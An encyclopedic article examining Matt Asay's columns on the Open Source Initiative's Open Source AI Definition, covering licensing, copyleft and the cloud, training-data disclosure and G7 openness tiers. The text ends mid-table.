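# Matt Asay on the Open Source Initiative's Open Source AI Definition

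## Asay, the Open Source Initiative and the attempt to define open source AI

Matt Asay is a software executive and a long-standing columnist for InfoWorld, a trade publication for software developers. In columns from around 2024, he followed a dispute over what "open source" should mean for artificial intelligence. The term has a fairly exact meaning for ordinary software, maintained by a small US non-profit, the Open Source Initiative (OSI). That meaning does not fit AI models neatly, so the OSI spent about two years on a separate standard, the Open Source AI Definition (OSAID), and released version 1.0 on 28 October 2024. Asay, a former OSI board member, thought the organisation was applying an idea from packaged software to something it did not fit, and that most developers did not much care about the result.

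### What "open source" means for software

Programmers write software as source code, which is text that a trained person can read and edit. A program called a compiler usually turns that text into instructions for a machine. Someone who receives only the compiled version can run it but will find it very hard to change. The author of a program also normally holds the copyright automatically, so a stranger who can see the code still needs a licence, which gives permission to copy or alter it.

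The Open Source Definition (OSD) deals with these two obstacles, so it covers little besides source code and licences. Nine of its ten criteria concern the licence or the rights that come with it. Only the second concerns what the programmer must hand over, which is the source code in "the preferred form in which a programmer would modify the program". Deliberately scrambled code and the output of a translation tool do not count. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006) explains that source code is required because "you can't evolve programs without modifying them".

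Two of the licence criteria matter a good deal for AI. A licence may not exclude any person or group, and it may not rule out any field of use. The OSI gives bans on business use and genetic research as examples of what it will not accept. A company that wants to publish its code but stop rivals from selling it will tend to conflict with one of these criteria. If it goes ahead anyway, the result is a "source-available" licence, which lets people read the code and mostly use it, but with restrictions that the OSD forbids.

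The definition allows both copyleft and permissive licences. Copyleft licences, such as the GNU General Public License (GPL), require anyone who distributes a modified version to keep it under the same terms. Permissive licences, such as Apache and MIT, let people do almost anything with the code, including putting it in closed products.

The OSD is based on guidelines that the programmer Bruce Perens wrote for Debian, a version of the Linux operating system. The OSI, founded in 1998, applies it to new licences one at a time. According to FOSS Force, a news site about free software, a licence counts as open source only if it meets the definition and the OSI's board approves it. The OSI is therefore reviewing a legal document, and once it has approved a licence, any programmer can attach that licence to a project. Nobody needs to examine the project beyond checking that the source code is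 there.

### The parts of an AI model

A large language model starts from training data, an enormous quantity of text that developers collect, filter and split into short units called tokens. Training code runs this text through a network of simple calculations. At each step, the network predicts a bit of text, and the code measures how far off the prediction was and adjusts the numbers inside the network to shrink the error slightly. After many steps, the developers stop and keep the numbers, which are called weights or parameters. A large model has billions of them.

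To use a set of weights, a person also needs the architecture (the plan of how the calculations connect) and inference code, which runs an input through the weights to produce an output. In version 1.0 of its AI definition, the Open Source Initiative uses "model" to mean the architecture, parameters and inference code together. The developers used training data and training code to make the model, but a user can run it without seeing either.

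The weights have a decent claim to be the source code, because the usual way to change a finished model is to train its weights a little further on new examples, which does not require the original data. But nobody can read weights the way a programmer reads code, and in that respect they look more like the compiled program. OpenForum Europe's *OFE statement on the release of OSI Open Source AI Definition 1.0* supports the definition but concedes that a model, unlike source code, is not inherently understandable to a human.

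The rival candidate is the training data, which Schneier on Security's *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”* (2024) treats as the source code of a neural network. The post describes the data as "how the model gets programmed" and calls the OSI's definition terrible for allowing secrecy about it. The OSI disagrees that data is equivalent to source code, and its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* contrasts large language models with the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. People wrote the kernel, other people can read it, and anyone can reliably rebuild the same compiled program from the same source, whereas even the creators of a large language model struggle to repeat a training run and get the same result.

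The remaining part, the training code, is the most like ordinary source code because people wrote it and can read it, but without data it produces no model. One could compare it to a compiler, which the OSD has never required anyone to publish. The OSI answers that compilers are standardised, so a programmer can get a suitable one, while each developer's training code is more or less unique to that developer.

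None of these candidates does for a model quite what source code does for a program, and the OSI gave this as its reason for starting the project. It says that at the outset nobody had a clear answer about which form of an AI system people would prefer to modify.

### From the first drafts to version 1.0

Work on the definition began in 2023. The board of the Open Source Initiative (OSI) wanted to move quickly because companies were already labelling their products "open source AI", and it set a deadline of October 2024. According to the OSI's account of the process, the board also set two conditions. The definition needed support from the people who develop, deploy and use AI systems and from those whom AI decisions affect. It also had to come with real examples of systems that passed, so that it could not describe an ideal that no system met.

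The public phase opened in February 2024, according to the timeline in the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*. That month the OSI called for volunteers, gave a talk at the FOSDEM conference in Brussels, started regular online town halls and released draft 0.0.5. The draft contained a preamble, the definition itself and a checklist for evaluating licences, which continued the OSI's earlier practice of testing legal documents. Volunteer groups reviewed existing AI systems and considered which components a person would need in order to study or change them.

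Meanwhile, the OSI toured with the drafts. *What is Open Source AI* lists scheduled stops in Pittsburgh in May, Paris and Madrid in June, New York and Lagos in July, Hong Kong in August, and Vienna and Buenos Aires in September. A release candidate with all its parts complete followed in early October.

The OSI sorted its stakeholders into six groups: AI system creators, licence writers, regulators, licensees, users, and people affected by the systems' decisions. The release candidate needed at least two supporters from each group, and the final version needed at least five. This tested the breadth of support more than the number of supporters, since thirty people could have met the final requirement.

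Version 1.0 came out at All Things Open, an industry conference in Raleigh, North Carolina. In the Open Source Initiative's announcement (2024), board chair Carlo Piana called the process thorough, inclusive and fair. Executive director Stefano Maffulli acknowledged "the occasional heated exchange" and described the text as a starting point. In August 2026 the OSI was still presenting version 1.0 as its definition.

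The definition rests on four freedoms, which the OSI took from the Free Software Definition, an older text of the free software movement. People must be free to:

- use the system for any purpose, without asking permission;
- study how it works and inspect its components;
- modify it for any purpose, including to change its output;
- share it, with or without modifications, for any purpose.

The freedom to modify a system is of little use without its components, so the definition also lists what a developer must publish. This includes the model's parameters, which the OSI says might include snapshots from intermediate stages of training. The code must be complete, showing how the developer processed and filtered the data, how they trained the model and with what settings, and how to run it. The developer must also publish "data information", a detailed description of the training data, even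 if the data itself stays private.

These requirements still apply when a company releases only part of a system. A developer who publishes weights alone cannot call them "open source weights" under the definition, because that term also requires the code and data information behind them. Such a release is commonly called "open weights".

The legal wording is looser than in the OSD. Code must carry an OSI-approved licence, but parameters need only come under approved "terms". The OSI chose that word because it did not know whether copyright covers model weights, and if it does not, there may be nothing to license. The OSI still requires those terms to leave people free to use, study, modify and share the parameters.

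Volunteers tested the definition on a dozen language models to provide the examples the board had asked for. Five passed: Pythia from the non-profit EleutherAI, OLMo from the research institute AI2, Amber and CrystalCoder from the LLM360 project, and Google's T5. Three more, BLOOM, Starcoder2 and Falcon, would probably have passed with different legal terms. The four that failed included most of the models that developers would have recognised in 2024: Llama 2 from Meta, Grok from X, Phi-2 from Microsoft and Mixtral from the French company Mistral. They had missing components, incompatible terms or both.

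The OSI called these results a learning exercise, not a certification. It also said that it would continue to review only legal documents, not individual AI systems. This fits oddly with the definition it had just written, which requires a technical judgement about each release. A reader can check a licence in an afternoon, but someone must also judge whether the training data is described in enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The OSI left that judgement to public evaluations by the community.

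### Asay's career and his employer's licence

Asay has spent most of his working life at companies that sell or depend on open source software. He has a law degree from Stanford, where he concentrated on open source and other intellectual property licensing. He ran the Americas business of Alfresco, a content management start-up, and was chief operating officer of Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu Linux. He also worked at the database company MongoDB before joining Adobe. By 2020 he was managing the open source strategy and marketing team at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud computing business, according to All Things Open's *Matt Asay*. Redgate's *Most influential in the database community 2022* lists him as back at MongoDB, as vice president of partner marketing, and he later ran developer relations there.

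Asay is an emeritus member of the OSI's board. In *The future of open source will be messy*, he admits that he has historically believed open source is whatever the OSI says it is.

He has since left MongoDB. In April 2026, his profile on The Org, a site that collects company organisation charts, listed him as vice president of product marketing for Oracle's developer platform.

Asay's job at MongoDB matters because the company had its own dispute with the OSI. In October 2018 MongoDB moved its database from the GNU Affero GPL, an OSI-approved copyleft licence, to the Server Side Public License, which it had written itself. The new licence requires anyone who offers the database to others as a service to publish the source code of the whole service, including its management and backup software. The obvious targets were cloud providers such as AWS. MongoDB asked the OSI to approve the licence,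 revised it during the review, and withdrew it in March 2019 before the board ruled. In January 2021 the OSI said publicly that the licence was not an open source licence.

While Asay was telling InfoWorld's readers that the OSI had failed to keep up with technology, he was working for MongoDB, which had tried and failed to get the OSI's approval. The biography under his columns named the company, and in a column from the first half of 2024 that played down the alarm over companies changing their licences, he disclosed that he worked for one of them.

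Asay's interest in the MongoDB licensing dispute is a reason to discount what he writes about open source licences for the cloud. It is a good deal weaker as a reason to discount what he writes about AI models, because the AI definition has no bearing on MongoDB's database, though he often makes both complaints in the same column. His doubts about the importance of licences also predate the dispute. In 2023 he traced them to something he had written in 2014, four years before MongoDB changed its terms, and in between he worked for AWS, which was on the other side of the argument.

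### The columns

The following columns bear on the dispute. Two are marked as probable because they are listed without an author's name.

- July 2023: *The open source licensing war is over* (2023), on Llama 2 and software licensing. The analyst firm RedMonk quotes it under Asay's name.
- 1 January 2024: *Open source needs to catch up in 2024*, on licences, cloud and AI. Probably Asay's; the title and date come from the Open Source Initiative's *Publication* page for InfoWorld.
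- Spring 2024: a syndicated column by Asay on copyleft, the cloud and the wait for the OSI's AI guidance.
- By June 2024: the syndicated column with the disclosure, on relicensing, software security and access to AI.
- Between the release of version 1.0 and early January 2025: *The future of open source will be messy*, on Meta and the OSI.
- By April 2026: Briefly's *How much will openness matter to AI?*, a summary of an InfoWorld column on open models and commercial value. Probably Asay's.

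## Asay's argument that licence-based definitions do not fit AI

Asay made this argument before the OSI had drafted any of its AI definition. In July 2022, in *Open source isn't working for AI*, he recalled criticising Google and Yahoo in 2006 for keeping too much of their code to themselves. He now agreed with the reply he had received from Jeremy Zawodny of Yahoo and Chris DiBona of Google, who said that even if they published all of the code, nobody could do much with it because no outsider could reproduce the scale it ran at.

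The publisher Tim O'Reilly had made a related point in 2006. Users need a copy of packaged software to run it, but a company that runs a program on its own servers never gives them one. One of the old reasons for sharing source code had therefore disappeared.

Asay saw the same problem in AI. He borrowed the example of OPT-175B from the technology writer Mike Loukides. Facebook had announced this language model, which has 175 billion parameters, as a way to let more people study such systems. Anyone could download the code, but even universities lacked the hardware to train the model. Loukides thought that Google and OpenAI probably couldn't reproduce it either, because Facebook had tied it so closely to its own custom machines. Loukides suggested giving outside researchers free access through public APIs, which let them send inputs to the model and receive outputs while it stays on the owner's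 servers. Asay admitted that this was not open source as many people wanted it, but added, "That's probably OK."

Asay concluded that "we need to ditch our binary view of open source". He argued that companies should open up whatever helps their customers and outside developers, and he expected them to do so only where it suited them.

This gives up a lot, because a researcher with an API can see how a model responds but cannot examine its internals, change its weights or pass on a copy, and the owner can withdraw access. The OSD has also never guaranteed that people can afford to run a program. If a weather agency publishes a forecasting program that needs a supercomputer, the program is still open source, because the definition deals with permission. Asay is right that permission can be of very little practical use, but that doesn't show that the definition is faulty.

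### Copyleft and the cloud

By January 2024, Asay had moved from making this comparison to calling for a new definition. The standfirst of *Open source needs to catch up in 2024*, as reproduced by the Open Source Initiative, describes cloud and AI as having "outstripped open source licenses" and adds, "It's time for a new open source definition."

The cloud half of Asay's argument depends on how copyleft works. A company that improves a database under the GPL and sells copies must give its buyers the improved source code, because the duty to share applies when it hands over a copy. If the company instead runs the improved database on its own servers and charges customers to store their data there, the customers never receive a copy, so the company can keep its improvements secret.

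This also damaged a business model. MySQL, a database company, published its code under the GPL and sold a separate licence to firms that wanted to build the database into closed products. Those firms had to share their own code or pay, but a cloud provider could avoid both. In his spring 2024 column on copyleft, Asay recalled writing in 2004 that the GPL had created an exciting business model, and he argued that it "lost all potency" once the cloud arrived.

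The free software movement had already addressed cloud distribution with the Affero GPL (AGPL). Anyone who modifies an AGPL program and lets people use it over a network must offer those users the modified source. Asay called the AGPL a "hack" and a poor compromise. He wanted a new OSI-approved copyleft licence for the cloud, and he said that so many companies, including his employer, MongoDB, had turned to source-available licences mainly because the OSI had failed to deal with cloud distribution. He also suspected the OSI of judging motives, and thought it would reject the GPL if a company wrote the same text today.

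MongoDB's own history counts against Asay's view of the AGPL. AWS sells a rival database called DocumentDB, which imitates MongoDB's interface without using its code. RedMonk (2025) points out that MongoDB dropped the AGPL in October 2018 and AWS released DocumentDB in January 2019, which is too soon for AWS to have built it in response. AWS must have chosen to avoid the code while it was still under the AGPL. RedMonk is less sure that the licence would deter Chinese cloud providers, but it thinks the market is settling on the AGPL for commercial open source. Redis, whose licence change helped prompt Asay's column, added the AGPL as an option in May 2025.

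DocumentDB also suggests that a tougher licence would have done little for MongoDB's sales. The engineer Bryan Cantrill warned open source companies in a 2018 post, which Willison quotes, that cloud providers would rewrite the parts they needed. A copyright licence cannot stop them from doing so.

In his other spring 2024 column, Asay counted 14 cases of a single company relicensing its project, against more than 10,000 companies taking part in open source. In three of those cases, someone had forked the project, continuing the old open version independently. He used the count to argue that people were worrying too much about relicensing. Both the small count and that argument are hard to reconcile with his blaming the OSI for driving "so many companies" away.

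The OSI has a simpler explanation for source-available licences. LWN, a Linux news site, reported on an OSI discussion in which one speaker said companies use them to extract value while "free-riding on the concept of open source". On this view, users know at once what they may do under an approved licence, and they lose that benefit when a company writes its own restrictions. This explains the 14 cases at least as well as neglect by the OSI does, since the companies wanted to restrict competitors and the OSD forbids most ways of doing so.

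The cloud comparison also combines two largely unrelated problems. Google's code was useless to outsiders because they couldn't run it at Google's scale. The problem for MongoDB and Redis was that anyone, including AWS, could run their software.

Both problems have some counterpart in AI. Scale matters for training, and the copyleft gap reappears when a company trains an open-weight model further and offers the result only as a service. A GPL-style condition would not oblige the company to publish the new weights. But neither problem explains why the leading closed models are closed. Their owners have not licensed the weights to the public, and no definition of open source could require them to.

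### A new definition with the old principles

In his copyleft column, Asay wrote that there was no such thing as "open source AI", and that anyone who claimed to be certain what counted was "pretending". He quoted Mike Linksvayer, GitHub's head of developer policy, who said there was no settled definition, and Stefano Maffulli of the OSI, who said that licences needed rethinking. That was a fair description of spring 2024, when the OSI was still promising guidance by October. The OSI has since published a definition, though many people reject it.

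In the same column, Asay said he did not expect the OSI to change the OSD radically. He thought that the ban on restricting fields of use would survive and that the OSI would work out how to apply the old criteria to "floating point numbers, training data, and weights".

This is hard to reconcile with the January standfirst, which had called for a new definition a few months earlier. Editors often write standfirsts, so the wording may overstate what he wanted. The conflict is worse in the 2022 column, which is his own text. A ban on field-of-use restrictions is a binary test that a licence passes or fails regardless of how useful the model is. If Asay wanted to keep that test and have the OSI explain how it applies to AI, the OSI was already doing so and his complaint was mostly about speed. If he wanted to drop the binary view, he needed to say which freedoms he would give up, but he did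 not name any.

The OSI has since explicitly rejected the idea of a spectrum. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025), Maffulli told audiences in Amsterdam that open source is a threshold. Linux and BSD, another family of operating systems, have very different licences, but both meet it. People can still rank models by how much their developers publish, but a model must meet the threshold to be called open source.

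Like Asay, Richard Fontana, who describes himself as a former gatekeeper for open source licences, finds the definitions stale. In a talk that LWN covered, he said that the technology and business around software keep changing while the definitions stay the same, partly because the gatekeepers do not want to revise them.

How much the OSD needed revising to address the cloud problem depends on how precise it is. The software engineering professor Dirk Riehle (2023), in *The Future of the Open Source Definition*, called it a specification and a "sharp tool for making decisions". The lawyer Kyle Mitchell (2023), in *Intolerance Copyleft Definition*, replied that it is so vague where it matters that the winners of a dispute can always find something in it to cite. If Mitchell is right, the OSI could have approved a stronger cloud licence without rewriting the OSD. That is probably the most charitable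 reading of Asay's accusation that the OSI failed to apply the OSD to the cloud.

Bruce Perens, who wrote the original Open Source Definition (OSD), accepts about half of Asay's case. In ITPro's *Bruce Perens*, he says that open source licences "aren't working" and complains about the cost of compliance and how little developers earn. But FOSS Force (2025) reports that he wrote a post to show how easily the OSD applies to AI.

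### Training a model and using one

In the second spring column, Asay illustrated the scale problem with estimates that OpenAI spent $78 million on training GPT-4 and Google $191 million on Gemini Ultra. He questioned whether code is truly open if only the richest companies can afford to use it, and suggested that open source AI might be like code in a museum, which people can look at but cannot practically use. He wrote that the cloud industry had found ways round this, such as Kubernetes, Google's published software for running applications across many machines, and he hoped for something similar in AI.

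Both figures are for training closed models, whose weights outsiders cannot download. When a developer publishes a model's weights, it has already paid for the training, and users start from the finished model.

Training a model takes far more computation than running it, mainly because training processes many more tokens of text. A developer might train a model on a trillion tokens, while a long answer to a user's question takes a few thousand. Training also takes roughly three times as much arithmetic per token, since the code must work out how to adjust each weight. Someone who fine-tunes the model, which means training it a little further on their own examples, might use ten million tokens, about a hundred-thousandth of the original number.

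Memory is often the harder limit. At the common size of two bytes per weight, OPT-175B takes up 350 gigabytes, so it needs five of the 80-gigabyte chips common in data centres in 2022. A model with seven billion weights takes up 14 gigabytes and fits on a good gaming card. Developers can shrink a model by storing its weights less precisely, but this somewhat reduces its quality.

People were already using such models when Asay wrote about the museum. *AI's Linux Moment (Chapter 2)*, from the newsletter nextbigteng, gives the example of Mixtral 8x7B, which Mistral released in December 2023. It could run on a single graphics chip and matched or beat GPT-3.5, a much larger closed model, on various benchmarks. The newsletter also cites an experiment in which the company Anyscale found Llama 2 about as factually accurate as GPT-4 at summarising text, and much cheaper.

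Researchers could still do some further work on even the largest models of 2022. More than a thousand researchers worked together on BLOOM, a multilingual model slightly bigger than OPT-175B, and trained it on a French public supercomputer. According to the Canadian legal clinic CIPPIC, other researchers have since improved it.

The biggest open-weight models still need far more memory than an ordinary developer owns, but a developer can rent the hardware or pay a hosting company that already runs the model. This differs from the API access that Loukides proposed in 2022, because several companies can host the same weights. If one raises its prices or shuts down, users can switch to another or run the model themselves. Asay used the cloud to show that published code can be useless, but it has become one of the main ways people use open models.

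So the museum comparison no longer describes using models well, but it is much more accurate about making them. Few organisations can afford to train a leading model from scratch, and everyone else depends on one of them deciding to publish. The Open Source Initiative's *We Must Open the Frontier* (2026) backed calls for the US to develop more open models, which a definition cannot bring about by itself. Asay's older point about OPT-175B also still holds, because outsiders who cannot repeat a training run have to take part of the developer's account on trust.

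### O'Grady's case for a different name

Stephen O'Grady started from much the same premise as Asay, but argued that the term "open source" should not be extended to AI at all. He wrote this in RedMonk's *The Narrows Bridge* in October 2024, just before the OSI released version 1.0. He compared software to apples and AI to an apple pie, because source code is one ingredient of an AI project, usually not the most important, and the others differ from it in function and in law.

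O'Grady also worried that the new definition would be hard to explain. The OSI had sorted training data into four categories with different rules for each, while its critics could say in one sentence that the old Open Source Definition (OSD) requires all the source code and the new one does not require all the data. He accepted that the critics might be wrong in practice, since he thought two or three organisations at most could rebuild a large model even if they had everything needed to do so. He still expected the critics to win the argument, and feared that this would damage the OSD as well.

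His third objection was that a new definition might not change anyone's behaviour, because a company that ignored the existing OSD could ignore the new definition too. Meta, for example, called its Llama models open source even though their licence restricted use by competitors, which the OSD plainly forbids. O'Grady also criticised columnists who held the OSI responsible for Meta's conduct. He named nobody, but Asay's account of source-available licences has the same weakness, because it blames the OSI for companies' own decisions.

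O'Grady wanted to leave the OSD unchanged and give AI a new term, such as "Public AI". The precedent was "Fair Source", a separate label for companies that wanted commercial protections open source does not allow. O'Grady's proposal is more consistent than Asay's position because it keeps the OSD strict and lets the new term be as flexible as people like.

O'Grady conceded that a new name would work only with broad support, and Meta could ignore it as easily as the old definition. The EU's AI Act already contains exemptions for open source AI, as the Open Source Initiative points out, and a new name would not help regulators decide which models qualify.

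In The New Stack's *The Open Source AI Definition* (2024), Amanda Brock, who runs the industry body OpenUK, recalled earlier talk of "open source mobile" and "open source cloud". A year later she told FOSS Force that people should apply existing definitions to the code and the data, and add a new one for models only where there is a gap. This approach handles the legal differences between the parts well, but it does not establish whether the available parts are enough for a user to change the whole system.

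### The OSI's reply

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) agrees with more of Asay's premise than he acknowledges. In its account of the drafting process, the OSI says that by 2022 it could see that "a simple translation" of the Open Source Definition would not work for AI. In its first phase of research, it found the traditional view of software licensing insufficient.

The Open Source Initiative reaches a different conclusion than Asay. It applies the OSD's "preferred form" criterion to an AI system by asking what a person would need to change the system on equal terms with its developer. With an answer to that question, it holds, the old principles carry over.

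The OSI had its volunteer groups vote on the components of four systems. The resulting recommendations listed the training and inference code, the architecture and the parameters as required, and the code for preparing data as likely required. They listed training datasets only as "maybe required".

This answers Asay's complaint that an old idea cannot be applied to new objects, because the criterion was always about what people need to make changes. But it does not justify keeping the licence as the main test. When volunteers checked real systems against drafts of the definition in 2024, most could not finish because they could not find documentation showing whether the required components were available. The Open Source Initiative took this as a reason to go on certifying licences rather than systems. It is also good evidence for Asay's argument, since approving the legal terms was the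 easy part and gave the volunteers little information about whether anyone could rebuild or change the model.

In one respect, the new AI definition depends more on the OSI's approval than the OSD does, because it makes that approval a requirement. Mitchell (2024) notes in *OSI AI* that the OSD never mentions the OSI, so in principle anyone can read its ten criteria and judge a licence for themselves.

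## Whether training data must be released along with the weights

The most disputed part of the Open Source Initiative's definition concerns training data. A developer must publish the weights and all the code, but can keep the data private and supply "data information" instead. The OSI requires that information to be detailed enough that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system".

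This information must include a complete description of all the data, including where it came from, what it contains, and how the developer chose, labelled and filtered it. The developer must also list all the data that is publicly available or that third parties can supply, including for a fee, and say where to get it.

The definition doesn't say what "substantially equivalent" means. It might mean a model that scores about as well on standard tests, or one that behaves much the same on almost any input, which is far harder to achieve and to check. It can't mean an identical model, because even the original developers struggle to repeat a training run exactly. "Skilled person" is a legal term for someone with the knowledge and experience to do a particular job, but a graduate student and an engineer at Google would need very different amounts of detail.

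In its answers to common questions, the Open Source Initiative sorts training data into four classes:

- Open data, which anyone may copy and reshare. The developer must share it.
- Public data, such as web pages, which others can inspect for as long as it stays online. The developer must say where to find it.
- Obtainable data, which others can get, sometimes by paying. The OSI compares it to a part that people have to buy for an open hardware design.
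- Unshareable data, such as medical records. The developer must describe it closely enough for a hospital to build a dataset with the same structure from its own patients.

These answers are stricter than the definition. They include all legally shareable data in what people need to modify a system, whereas version 1.0 requires only descriptions and lists. A publisher that trained a model on its own back catalogue could lawfully release the text, but the definition does not require it to.

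### Making a model forget

How much the missing training data matters depends on what people want to do with the model. For example, a developer might want a downloaded language model to forget one newspaper's articles.

With the weights alone, the developer can type in the opening lines of some articles and see whether the model continues them word for word. If it does, they can train the weights a little further so that each step makes the model worse at predicting those articles, mixing in other text to protect its general ability. This takes little compute and often stops the model from repeating the articles. But it is hard to tell how much the model has forgotten. It may have learned the same facts from other sites that quoted the newspaper, and a bit more training on related text can sometimes bring the passages back.

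If the developer also has the training code and the data information, they can train a new model from scratch without the newspaper's articles. They can download the public sources and buy the data that is for sale, but they must leave out or replace any data that was private. The OSI expects this, and gives retraining without the non-public data as an example of what people could do. But the new model will differ from the old one in ways unrelated to the newspaper, and some of the public pages will have gone offline.

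With the full data, the developer can search for every copy and long quotation of the articles, delete them, and train on the rest. Apart from the randomness of training, any difference between the two models then comes from the missing articles. The developer might not have to repeat the whole run. If the first article appeared 800 billion tokens into a trillion-token run, and the developer had saved the weights just before that, they could repeat only the last fifth. But developers usually shuffle their data, so the first article would probably appear much earlier.

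In an LWN discussion in October 2024, one reader wrote that they couldn't make a model "unlearn" something without the original data and a full training run. That is right if unlearning means removing every trace of the material. But the weights are often enough to stop a model from repeating it, and almost nobody could afford to retrain a leading model from scratch.

### The case for requiring the data

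Bradley Kühn works at the Software Freedom Conservancy, a non-profit that supports free software projects. Three days after the release, in *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of "Open Source"*, Kühn (2024) objected that the public could not reproduce the process that created these models. He believes that publicly available, freely licensed training data is "the ideal and preferred form for modification".

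This uses the OSI's own test, equal terms with the developer, against it. A developer who has kept the data can remove the newspaper and retrain on everything else, which someone with only a description of the data cannot quite do.

Studying training data costs far less than training a large model on it. A researcher with modest hardware can search a dataset for private emails, or check whether it contains questions from a standard test, which would inflate the model's score. A description of the data will rarely be detailed enough for either task. This is the best argument for requiring the data, because it holds even if, as people often object, hardly anyone could afford to retrain a large model.

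Kühn thought the OSI had made a mistake, but he was less certain how to correct it. He did not know whether freely licensed public data was the only way to respect users' rights, and he expected the question to take at least a decade to answer. In the meantime, he wanted the OSI to call its text "recommendations". He argued that the OSI, with so few systems to examine in 2024, had been inclined to accept whatever the first companies did.

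He also blamed the OSI's insistence that some existing system had to pass. That can't be the whole explanation, because the OSI could have required the data and still had existing systems that passed. *The G7 on Open Source vs Open Weights* (O'Grady, 2026) points out that OLMo and Pythia, two of the five systems that passed, come with their training data as well as their code and weights.

The security expert Bruce Schneier complained on his blog, Schneier on Security, that the definition allows "secret training data and mechanisms". The definition requires a developer to publish the complete training code, so he was wrong about the mechanisms. He was partly right about the data, because the developer must disclose its origin and character but can withhold its contents. Stefano Maffulli of the OSI replied in the comments that a developer must release "all the data that one can legally share",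 but the clause on data information that he quoted contains no such requirement.

### Data that cannot be shared

The OSI's case is strongest in medicine. The law may let a hospital train a model on its patients' records while forbidding it to publish them. If the definition required the release of all training data, that model could never be open source, however much else the hospital released. The OSI makes a similar argument about Indigenous knowledge, which communities often protect under rules that don't fit ordinary licences.

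Maffulli also raised federated learning. Hospitals, for example, can each train a shared model on their own records and send back only the changes to the weights, so the developer who combines those changes never sees the records. An outsider with the weights, the code and a good description of the data is then in nearly the same position as that developer, which is what the OSI's test requires.

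Copyright affects many more models. A developer may be confident that training on a collection of web pages is lawful in their own country, but much less confident that it is lawful elsewhere. According to an article on the All Things Open website, requiring developers to publish their training data could push them into breaking copyright law. It would also limit open source models to smaller datasets than their closed rivals use.

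A post on the OSI's forum, *Squaring the Circle of Open Source AI without Data*, answers part of this by separating public data from open data. People can download public data even if they have no clear right to republish it, so a definition could require developers to use sources that others can also reach. The post gives the example of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages that critics treat as too risky for open source AI but that the post describes as "so clean AWS agreed to host it for free". This approach deals with the size of the datasets fairly well, but it doesn't help the hospital, and each new user must still work out whether they may train on the material.

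Schneier conceded the medical point and proposed calling such models "open weights". But this would give a hospital that had published all its code and a full account of its data the same label as a company that had published only the weights.

The OSI's other argument is that training data does not play the same role for weights that source code plays for a program. Mark Collier, who took part in the drafting as chief operating officer of the Open Infrastructure Foundation, wrote that his first instinct had been to require the raw data. He came to think the comparison was weak, partly because source code gives explicit instructions while data influences a model only through patterns. He also put the cost of reproducing a frontier model at more than $100 billion, over five hundred times the estimate for Gemini Ultra that Asay quoted that year.

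According to RedMonk, the OSI said the AI researchers it consulted agreed that the weights mattered more than the original data. That is probably true for most changes to a model, since people usually want to add a skill or adjust the model's style, but it is much less true when they want to remove something.

The OSI's exception is also broader than its reasons justify. Patient privacy is a good reason to withhold patient records, but it doesn't justify exempting a publisher that would simply prefer not to release its back catalogue. Cotton reports in *Can We Move Forward with the Open Source AI Definition?* that the UN-endorsed Digital Public Goods Alliance would keep a stricter rule and still require published training data before recognising an AI system as a digital public good.

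### Asay on training data

Asay did not take a clear side. In 2022 he wanted researchers to have enough access to reproduce a model's successes and failures, but thought they could do without the full code and infrastructure. In spring 2024 he was still waiting for the OSI's guidance. Late that year he reported that version 1.0 had disappointed some of the OSI's "most ardent supporters" by not requiring open data, but did not say whether he agreed with them.

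Asay came closest to discussing the release of training data in an April 2025 InfoWorld column on DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. Slashdot's *Open Source Advocate Argues DeepSeek is 'a Movement'* quotes the column at length. DeepSeek had released the weights of its R1 model under the permissive MIT licence, with a paper on how it trained the model. Asay called this "Linux all over again" and thought that governments could no longer contain the models, because tens of thousands of developers were already adapting them.

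In the column, Asay described developers scrambling to match DeepSeek "but this time as open source software", which implies that DeepSeek's own release was not fully open source. He cited OpenSeek, a project by the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, and an attempt by Hugging Face, a company that hosts models for download, to rebuild DeepSeek's R1. But elsewhere in the column he called DeepSeek's models "open source".

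The Linux comparison doesn't work well for DeepSeek. Anyone with the Linux source code can rebuild the kernel, but Blankvoort and Dingemanse (2025), writing for the European Open Source AI Index, found that DeepSeek had not disclosed its training data or crucial parts of its training process. They rated its models "open weights" at best. One Slashdot reader raised a similar objection to Asay, asking for models that people could reproduce.

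OpenSeek is a better example of what Asay had in mind. He described it as building on DeepSeek's open-weight models, but the project's own statement, which a poster copied into the OSI forum thread *DeepSeek-R1*, describes a plan to develop new models and open up the whole training process. The project offered its code and weights under the Apache licence and its data under a Creative Commons licence. The poster thought it would meet the OSI's definition. Another participant replied that there was no model yet, because the main training had only just begun, and was unsure whether the data information would be good enough.

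According to the same statement, academic work that followed DeepSeek often lacked complete code, computing power and good data. So the people Asay admired for extending DeepSeek's work first had to make up for what DeepSeek had left out. This is a reasonable argument for publishing data, but Asay did not make it.

### What developers publish

Most leading open models fall well short of the point that Kühn and the OSI disagree about. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026, updated in September) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none shipped the "data recipe" the OSI asks for. That requirement comes from the OSI's AI definition, but Mozilla slightly confuses matters by printing the ten criteria of the older software definition, which never mention training data, beside this result.

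The OSI's argument about medical records doesn't explain why these developers withheld the recipe, because a recipe only describes the data. A hospital can say how it collected and filtered its records without publishing any of them. Commercial caution is a likelier reason, since a company that lists its sources helps rivals copy its model and gives copyright holders evidence for a lawsuit.

O'Grady's mid-2026 survey is consistent with this. Of its 68 models, 28 were closed, 20 had an open source licence and 20 had a more restrictive one. O'Grady judged that none qualified as open source AI. Several lacked complete training code, although publishing code raises no privacy problem. IBM documented its training in detail but did not publish the code, and Meta published scripts for fine-tuning only. DeepSeek went furthest by publishing code for some of the later training stages.

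Both counts focus on prominent models. O'Grady left out OLMo and Pythia because they were not competitive with the others, and Mozilla itself describes a Swiss public consortium that released a model's weights, data and training code. Full release is therefore possible, but most of the companies with the strongest models have chosen not to do it.

### The G7's four tiers

O'Grady sorted the models with a scheme that G7 digital and technology ministers approved in Paris on 29 May 2026. RedMonk reported on the scheme but did not write it. The Open Source Initiative (2026) says its staff helped draft the document over three months and took part in the negotiations.

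The G7 (2026) document is non-binding. In all four tiers, the developer releases the weights and the code for running the model free of charge. The tiers differ in what else the developer must provide:

| Tier | Training code | Training data | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open source AI with open data | Required | Required in full | Open source |
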